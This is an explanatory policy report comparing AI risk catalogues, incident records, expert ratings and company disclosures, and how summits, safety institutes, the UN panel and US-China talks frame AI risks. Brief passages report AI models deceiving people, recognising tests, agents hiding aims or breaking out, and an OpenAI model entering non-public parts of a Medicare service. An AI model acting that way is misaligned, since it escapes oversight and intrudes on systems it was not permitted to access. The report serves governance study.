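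## What catalogues of AI risks contain, compared with recorded incidents

An official who learns about AI risks from one document will miss those it leaves out. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have therefore compiled the risks listed in existing classification schemes into a public database, the AI Risk Repository, with a quotation and page number for each. The MIT group has since used its categories to sort news reports, laws and company statements, and other researchers have used them to sort developers' notes. Readers can therefore compare which risks developers, journalists, lawmakers and companies pay attention to.

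### Building the AI Risk Repository

The work began with a systematic review, a literature search that follows rules set in advance. *The AI risk repository* reports that the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for papers about AI, risk and frameworks. The team kept only documents that proposed their own broad classification, and left out lists confined to one sector or one kind of risk. It also excluded everything not in English because it lacked the resources for translation. This leaves out Chinese-language research, so the repository is weaker evidence of what Chinese experts worry about.

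There were too many results to read in full, so the team used software trained on the reviewers' first decisions to rank the most promising papers first. The team had named four papers that any good search should find. The software ranked one of them several thousand places down, but a second program ranked it in the top two. The team then followed up references and citations, and asked the chosen documents' authors and other experts what was missing. The first version drew on 43 documents.

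The team copied each risk as originally described, then tried to fit every risk into an existing classification scheme. When a risk didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They ended up with two schemes because broad causes such as "diffusion of responsibility" could not be combined with narrow problems such as noisy training data.

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

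- **Entity:** does a decision or action by a human or by an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** is it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer for descriptions that are unclear. Voice-clone fraud would be human, intentional and post-deployment.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The MIT team started with a list of six domains from Google DeepMind and added a seventh for AI system safety, failures and limitations. Some risks fit two domains. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both misuse and system safety, which has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities. The coders put each risk in the single domain that seemed most relevant.

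### Counting entries and counting documents

The repository grew from about 770 risks from 43 frameworks in August 2024 to over 1,700 risks in version 4, in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest count at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The most detailed breakdown comes from the early 2025 version of the database, which contains 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. Its sources attribute 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, and leave the rest unclear. They present 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports a much wider gap in the original version, with 51% attributed to AI and 34% to humans. The frameworks the team added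 later presumably put more emphasis on people. These shares reflect which risks the sources wrote about, so they can change even if the risks themselves do not.

Entry counts also depend on how finely authors divide their subject. An author who splits fraud into 20 varieties adds 20 entries. Nine frameworks added in April 2025 supplied roughly a third of the risks listed at that point. Counting the documents that mention each risk avoids this problem and gives a different ranking. Unfair discrimination makes up only 6% of the entries but appears in 63% of the documents, more than any other subdomain. Toxic content makes up more of the entries, at 8%, but appears in 33% of the documents.

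Some subjects get little attention by either measure. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, accounts for 1% of entries, and the welfare of AI systems accounts for less. No document covers all 24 subdomains. The average is eight, so an official who plans a meeting from one typical framework starts with a third of the subjects.

### What developers write down

A model card is a developer's documentation of a model, ideally including its risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and most of those sections contained just the platform's unfilled template. The 9,668 cards with real content in that section mentioned risks 37,401 times. Removing repetitions left 2,863 distinct risks.

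They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into MIT's domains. It agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50. They then compared the developers' risks with an earlier version of the repository, which represents researchers, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The researchers' column in the table below uses the larger 2025 version of the repository, whose shares are similar.

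| Domain | Researchers' risks (repository, 2025) | Developers' mentions (model cards, 2024) | Recorded incidents (to January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 44% | 27% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as over-reliance | 7% | Under 1% | 2% |
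| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | Under 2% | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 37% | 24% |

Four fifths of the developers' mentions of risk concern bias or technical faults. Many are very specific, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). One would expect this from people who build and test models, and it is useful because those two domains also account for half of the recorded incidents. But developers hardly mention jobs, over-reliance or the environment, and misuse makes up only 4% of their mentions, compared with 22% of incidents. The only warning on one video model's card is that it "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent fraud.

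The developers' column counts every mention of a risk, including copies, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others. So a popular model's warnings are counted again each time someone adapts the model and keeps its card.

Effects on society make up 19% of the risks researchers describe but only 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight, because such harms take longer to appear and seldom make the news. But they say both groups overlook misuse and misinformation, which they call the largest share of incidents. This is true only if the two domains are added together, which gives 35%. Bias is the largest single domain, and bias and technical faults together make up 51% of incidents.

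Developers can fairly be accused of a blind spot on misuse. For researchers, the overall gap on misuse is small, and the important difference is in which types of misuse they cover. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents but only 5% of the repository's risks. Researchers who write about misuse give about as much space to cyberattacks and weapons as to these, though cyberattacks and weapons were very rare among the incidents.

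These figures also depend on the classification scheme. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same developers' risks into DeepMind's six domains, which have no category for technical faults, the share for representation and toxicity rose to over 62%. The share rose because GPT-4o assigned the technical faults to the closest available domain.

### Why incident counts cannot rank risks

The number of recorded incidents has grown since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, now uses a language model to classify about 1,600 of them, according to its *How is AI harming us?*. In this larger set, misuse is the largest category even without counting misinformation, and the initiative reports that the vast majority of the misuse is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. About half of all incidents are intentional. A delegation that ranked risks by these counts would put fraud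 first and spend little time on jobs.

Incident counts can miss gradual societal harms, partly because an incident has to be an event. If a copywriter loses clients to AI one by one over two years, there is no date to record and no single AI system to identify as the cause, and probably no journalist will write about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows at most three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year up to 2025, but those counts don't measure how many people's livelihoods AI has harmed.

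Incident records do not include harms that have not happened yet. Less than 1% of the incidents up to January 2025 involved AI systems pursuing their own goals, compared with 7% of the risks in the repository. An agenda based on those incidents would have left this risk out eighteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Reporting is also uneven. A faked video of a politician is meant to be seen, but a person rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn why. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. That share may reflect what journalists notice as much as what does most harm. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to slides on NIST's website.

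A cause's share of incidents can fall even as the number of incidents it causes rises. The share caused by unreliable or incapable systems fell between 2021 and 2025, but reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME. If such systems caused 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 45 of 150 in the next, their share would fall from 40% to 30%, even though they caused five more incidents.

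A count also gives a small embarrassment the same weight as a death. Severity scores would help if people agreed on them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance, was only 0.31. The pilot was small, and the reviewers had to rely on reports that were often incomplete, but other users of the database have to rely on the same reports.

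Incident counts are still good evidence that a harm is already happening. They justify giving fraud more space than most lists do, but not giving less to unemployment or loss of control.

### Expert judgement and company statements

For harms with no track record, researchers can instead ask people who study them. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged how much harm might result from each of the repository's 24 subdomains by 2030.

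Experts gave the highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The five averages were nearly equal, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Competitive dynamics rated this high despite filling only 1% of the repository, so the number of entries on a subject is evidently a poor guide to how seriously experts take it.

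The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. "Catastrophe" included a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, which they may tend to think important. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% named any one risk. The study is better evidence for putting a risk on an agenda than for ranking it precisely.

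Large companies talk about a different set of risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including the top 100. Of those 100, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and discrimination was the most common subject among the rest. None of the 100 mentioned concentration of power or competitive dynamics, and only four mentioned dangerous capabilities.

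Across all the risks, experts' severity ratings and companies' acknowledgement had a rank correlation of −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). A correlation of 1 would mean that companies most often acknowledged the risks experts thought worst. The estimate is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that companies concentrate on the gravest risks. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. Bias also comes first in the model cards.

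A company that doesn't mention a risk may still know about it and manage it privately. The sample also excludes several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed. Still, a company that hopes to dominate a market has little reason to name concentrated power among its risks. Governments that rely on companies to propose topics will probably hear less about this risk.

### What laws and policies cover

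Laws, standards and other governance documents also cover some AI risks less than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort about 1,000 of these documents by subject, drawing on an archive at Georgetown University's CSET. The most widely covered subjects included security flaws, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. "Governance failure" also scored high, but the classifier tended to find that subject wherever a document used the language of governance. The least covered subjects included the welfare of AI systems, risks from many interacting agents, the devaluation of human creative work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

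Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals, so the results are weak evidence about other countries. The results suggest that lawmakers write most readily about risks for which they already have legal concepts and technical tests. These are less developed for concentration of power, which is also missing from company statements, although experts rate it among the most severe risks.

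AIR 2024, published by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues as *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), covers more countries but fewer texts. It draws on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. Zeng and colleagues extracted 314 risk categories and arranged them in a hierarchy under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

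A list this detailed suits people who test models, because they can write questions for each category. It is far too long for a negotiator, who will find the four top-level headings more useful. The company side is also biased by the form of its documents, because a usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. It can forbid scam messages, but it tends to omit harm that no single customer causes, such as job losses, even if the company worries about that harm.

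### The divide between ethics and safety research

AI ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and on harm that AI already does, while AI safety researchers have tried to anticipate dangers from increasingly capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences with 1,780 safety papers gathered from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

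Some concerns appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers dealt with people who have no way to challenge an automated decision, software that manages workers, and data collected without consent. Safety papers dealt with systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach an answer. An organiser who invited experts from only one field would probably never hear about the concerns specific to the other.

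Ethics and safety researchers also share subjects, including misuse, opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but they ask different questions about them. For models that anyone can download, ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable when something goes wrong, while safety researchers ask how criminals might use the model. Both questions matter to a government deciding whether to restrict such models.

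Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to score each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 listed both sets of concerns with little discussion, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other side's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in that last group. Some argued that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. The agents' break-outs of 2026 have since weakened that objection.

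The 95.4% figure needs context because a paper on a narrow technical method has little reason to discuss a dispute between two fields, and specialists in most subjects ignore neighbouring fields. The scoring was also difficult. Agreement between the model and the human checkers was only moderate at first, and it improved after the humans read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

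The small group of 59 papers that connect the fields often discusses whose values an AI system should follow. None of them deals with making models robust against attack, although about a fifth of the papers that don't connect the fields do. Yet safeguards from the two fields can interfere with each other. For example, methods that reduce toxic output have made models more biased against marginalised groups. If separate working groups negotiate standards for harmful content and fairness, neither may notice that meeting the first standard makes it harder to meet the second.

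## How summits, safety institutes and the United Nations divide the subject

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, lasted two days and had room for about 100 people. Its British hosts could not give equal time to the concerns of ethics and safety researchers, and they gave most of the time to safety. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi, and the United Nations talks that began in 2026, covered many more subjects and grouped them by theme instead of by kind of risk.

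### Three kinds of risk at Bletchley Park

To prepare the guests, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper about general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. *Frontier AI* sums up their main dangers as misuse, societal harms and loss of control. Like the World Internet Conference's list, this division mixes causes of harm with what is harmed, so a faked video in an election campaign could be both misuse and a societal harm.

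As host, the UK government chose a narrower focus for the summit itself. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists two areas of focus, misuse and loss of control. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international work, such as that of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

The discussions did not quite follow this plan. They covered four kinds of risk, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

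| Category in the discussion paper | Part of the summit's stated focus? | Discussion at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Misuse, mainly by people and groups outside government |
| Loss of control | Yes | "Rogue AI", and how to keep very capable systems aligned with human aims |
| Societal harms | No | AI safety and the spread of AI through society |
| No category of its own | No | Unexpected capabilities in the most advanced models |

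An unexpected capability is a source of risk rather than a kind of harm. A surprising skill in chemistry could lead to misuse, and one in deception could lead to loss of control. In the discussion paper's account of how models improve, officials wrote that nobody could reliably predict a larger model's new abilities. Discussing such surprises separately still made sense, because the first step is the same whichever harm might follow. Session chairs called for rigorous testing of new models in secure conditions, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023).

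The summit thus covered societal harms but gave them lower priority. The UK government wrote in its summit report that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. Some replied that wider societal effects might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

The hosts also wanted countries to combat misuse by "non-state actors", which leaves out governments that track their critics and armies that build autonomous weapons. This narrower meaning of misuse probably made it easier to bring American and Chinese officials together.

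The discussion paper also differed from the summit in excluding specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The summit's scope included specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. An official who prepared only from the paper would have learned more about societal harms than the agenda required, and nothing about specialised biology tools.

### Themes in Paris and New Delhi

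France organised its AI Action Summit in February 2025 around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and international governance. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, with working groups on seven subjects: human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

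A theme does not have to name a harm. "The future of work", for example, covers the jobs that AI creates as well as those it destroys, so a minister can attend that session without conceding that AI is dangerous. The change from sorting by harm to sorting by theme put both job losses and technical safety in different categories than before.

| Summit | Sorted by | Job losses | Technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
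| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Kind of risk | Left mainly to other forums | Most of the risk discussions |
| Paris, 2025 | Five themes | The future of work | Mainly under trust in AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Seven themes | Mainly under human capital | Safe and trusted AI |

Technical safety work continued, but much of it took place alongside the official programme. In November 2024, more than 45 experts met in San Francisco to write a research agenda for the Paris summit. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report that the group asked for better content filters, safeguards for AI agents, and more tests in languages other than English. Because they see safety as at least as much a property of systems as of models, they concentrated on tools that any company could add to an open model. Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities, a main concern at Bletchley,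 received less attention.

The group AI Safety Connect brought policymakers, companies and academics together in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued there that safety requires international coordination because the harms cross borders. Meetings like these can produce good ideas but cannot bind governments.

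The Paris declaration kept to broad themes, but the United States and the United Kingdom still declined to sign it. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

### The dispute over a wider agenda

People who wanted a wider agenda had objected to Bletchley's focus from the start. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*, a commentary from a group that studies automated decisions, argues that the choice of subject affects "who gets attention, and consequently who gets power". Well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, were already focused on frontier risks. In comments quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the word "frontier"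 a moving target that keeps existing models out of governance. For example, a model that discriminates against job applicants is no longer at the frontier once a more capable model appears, but employers may keep using it.

The hosts answered that other forums already dealt with such harms. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. This is a good reason for one summit to specialise, but a weaker one for countries outside the other forums, which often could not attend their meetings. CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

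Critics of the wider agenda worry about depth and continuity. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome the growth in participation at Paris and New Delhi, but write that agendas set by each host, informal rules and an improvised secretariat limit what the summits can achieve. A question about dangerous capabilities that one summit leaves open is not guaranteed a place on the next one's agenda. They propose two tracks of participation and additional technical meetings, so that wider public engagement does not crowd out work on the most advanced models.

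The small number of developers is a reason to hold small meetings. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A small meeting could therefore include the governments of most leading developers, and their experts could discuss test methods in more detail than 3,000 people could.

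Two tracks would protect the technical work, but governments would still have to decide who joins the smaller track. If only countries that build advanced models took part, the others would again have no say in which risks the tests cover. A country that builds no models may still know about harms that the builders miss, especially in its own languages.

### Seven domains for benefits and risks

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel in 2025, with 40 members from every region. The panel sorted the findings of its preliminary report into seven domains, which the United Nations (2026) listed on releasing it in July:

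- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in research, health care, schools and farming;
- effects on the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
- democracy, human rights and the information people rely on;
- culture, personal well-being and autonomy, and the safety of children;
- management, governance and reliability.

Most of these are areas of life or policy, so a single domain can contain both benefits and risks. An experiment in the education section shows why this is useful. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot and others with an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them through the steps. Compared with students who had no AI, the chatbot group did 48% better in practice and the tutor group 127% better. On a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot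 did worse, an effect that the tutor's design reduced. A list of risks would include the chatbot result as over-reliance, and an official might conclude that schools should ban AI. The comparison with the tutor suggests changing the product instead.

The panel also gives unequal capacity much more space than most risk lists do. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Schemes that sort harms tend to omit a lack of expertise, partly because it is not a harm in itself. But a government without people who can test a model has to accept the developer's word on every category of risk.

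Wider language coverage is another gain. AI models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This malfunction is model-level if the fault lies in training, but a tester who works only in English will not find it.

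Safeguards against misuse have the same weakness, since models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The panel adds that filters may not fit local habits, citing an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages. Safety here depends on capacity, because someone who knows the language and the payment system has to write the test.

The panel groups together harms to children that other schemes list separately under crime, privacy and companion chatbots. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. AI toys may also affect young children's emotional development. Because the panel starts from children's rights, it also considers what children could lose from restrictions. It warns that a complete ban on generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications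 in education and health care.

### Looking for loss of control

A reader who wants to know about one danger has a harder time. The panel discusses loss of control in at least four places:

| Part of the report | What the panel says there |
|---|---|
| Measuring AI capabilities | Models can deceive people and may recognise when they are in a test |
| AI agents | Existing oversight cannot adequately handle agents that hide their aims |
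| Security, systems and the environment | Loss of control is an alignment risk, along with bias and flattery |
| Management, governance and reliability | Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped |

The third of these domains also covers water use and electronic waste. An environment ministry and a cybersecurity agency could both claim it, but neither would necessarily have staff who understand deceptive models. The panel also wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. This settles a large part of the dispute over model-level safety, at least for testing, but it is easy to miss because it is one bullet point in the last domain. A nearby cross-reference for more on evaluation leads to the section on market concentration.

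The panel gives biological weapons even less space. It mentions them briefly in a box that is mostly about cyberattacks, and again in a list of gaps in the evidence, where it writes that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The coverage is brief partly because the United Nations limits the panel's mandate to the non-military domain. The panel therefore excludes malicious use of chemical and biological technology to the extent that it concerns the military.

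As the panel says, it did not set out to list every risk. Its domains suit a minister of education or health, who can read about both opportunities and dangers in one chapter. A negotiator working on loss of control would find the *International AI Safety Report* much more useful, because it has a separate section on the subject. An index by type of harm would help both readers, and the panel could add one to its first full report in 2027 without changing the domains.

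### Four clusters in Geneva

Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly had named seven subjects for the Dialogue, and the organisers combined them into four clusters. The United Nations page on the event shows which subjects are in each cluster.

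| Cluster | Subjects from the General Assembly's resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatibility of different approaches to governance |
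| Human rights | Respect for human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

Each pairing of topics affects what people discuss together. Open models are in the cluster on access, not the one on safety. The panel's report covers their benefits and risks together. A hospital that downloads a model can keep its patients' data at home, and no foreign company can cut off its access, but nobody can recall the model or monitor criminals who use it. A delegate who attended only the access discussion might hear only about the benefits.

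Safety shared its cluster with "interoperability", the ability of different countries' rules to work together. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* first subtitled the cluster "responsible and interoperable approaches". The final subtitle was "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", and the opening speeches kept closely to that theme. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, the facilitator compared AI rules to electrical sockets, which differ between countries but work with an adapter. A co-chair, Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed that countries agree on shared terms and comparable risk classifications before the next Dialogue, in May 2027.

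Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, warned that a shared taxonomy would not be enough. His company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found it harder than expected. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means a company must be able to explain its model, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, was more hopeful. His colleagues had compared the G7's Hiroshima process with a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and found many more similarities than gaps. Both accounts can be true, because frameworks can share aims and still require different paperwork. Bogantes Zamora's proposal would therefore need to include the rule behind each category as well as a common name.

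Technical safety largely disappeared from the results. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the whole event describe four areas of emerging agreement. The first three roughly match the clusters on opportunities, divides and human rights. The fourth, the need for international cooperation and interoperable approaches, reflects only the second half of the safety cluster. The co-chairs' observations are not binding, because the Dialogue is not a negotiation. But an official who reads only this summary will find no agreement on how to test models or keep control of agents.

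Some of this reflects what governments wanted. About 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, however. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, who called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. The agency adds that developing countries need help with evaluations and incident reporting. Money for a testing laboratory in Nairobi, for example, would count as capacity-building in the UN's clusters and would also improve safety.

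Opinions of the Dialogue differ. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from an alliance that works on digital rights, welcomes the attention to concentrated corporate power and to the needs of the global South, which civil society had long demanded. Tanner and colleagues report on a private discussion among experts two weeks after the Dialogue. Several thought the Geneva talks had given governments of the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. Both judgements seem fair, since the clusters gave every country a subject it could speak about without requiring any country to settle anything specific.

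### What safety institutes are for

A summit's risk categories are used for a few days, but a permanent institute uses its categories to decide whom to hire and what to test. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* mentions both realistic false content that could reduce public trust and the possibility of humanity losing control of advanced systems.

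In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased hiring, which the government had already left out of the Bletchley summit's focus, therefore fell outside the main work of its best-known testing body too. British regulators can still act on discrimination, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

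Despite its new name, the institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. Its researchers also led a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject that many schemes would call societal. The name still affects which projects are easy to justify when money is short, even though it does not determine all of them.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to test models. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

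An executive order issued the following month may matter more than the name. It lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this access will feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately. If it runs separately, the early access will go to agencies whose expertise is in cyberattacks, which may not look for problems such as emotional dependence or false medical advice.

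After these changes, the name of the institutes' international network no longer fit all its members. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By the end of 2025, its British member worked on "security" and its American member on "standards and innovation". In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

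The new title describes methods and mentions no risks. That has a practical advantage, since Japanese, British and American testers can compare ways of evaluating an agent even if their governments disagree about which dangers matter most. But it also leaves each member to choose which dangers to test for, so a harm outside every member's remit may go untested. Not everyone has adopted the title. In Geneva seven months later, the other co-chair of the safety discussion, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, urged delegates to work with the "International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes".

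## Choosing risks for talks between the United States and China

The international network of safety institutes began without China, so American and Chinese officials have to exchange information on AI in bilateral talks. Before each round, someone has to choose which risks to discuss. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Beijing has published no clear agenda, and this leaves much of the choice to Americans. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which has long run a Track II dialogue with the Brookings Institution.

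### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, focused on military uses of AI. The delegations were badly matched, since the American one was technical and the Chinese one political, and no second round followed for more than two years. In November 2024, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic helped organisations in 15 countries defend their systems, but none of the organisations was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

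President Trump visited Beijing the following month, and he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". He also said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he wanted to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

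The first session took place in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described it as a dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

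In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the American side expected the next discussions to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the agreement listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

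Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

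Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for one, so it is unclear whether the November round took place.

### One dialogue with two names

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two versions of the September agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese version doesn't contain it.

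In most writing on AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so the two versions may well mean the same thing. The difference in wording could still matter to the officials who run the incident channel. An American who takes "SI" in the older sense would report only accidents involving the most advanced models, while a Chinese counterpart might expect a warning about any faulty program that runs part of a power grid.

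As EconoTimes points out, the public documents don't define a reportable incident, name the channel's staff or describe what a government should do after an alert. A threshold for reporting is hard to set. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, an official in Washington would have no published rule for deciding whether to call Beijing.

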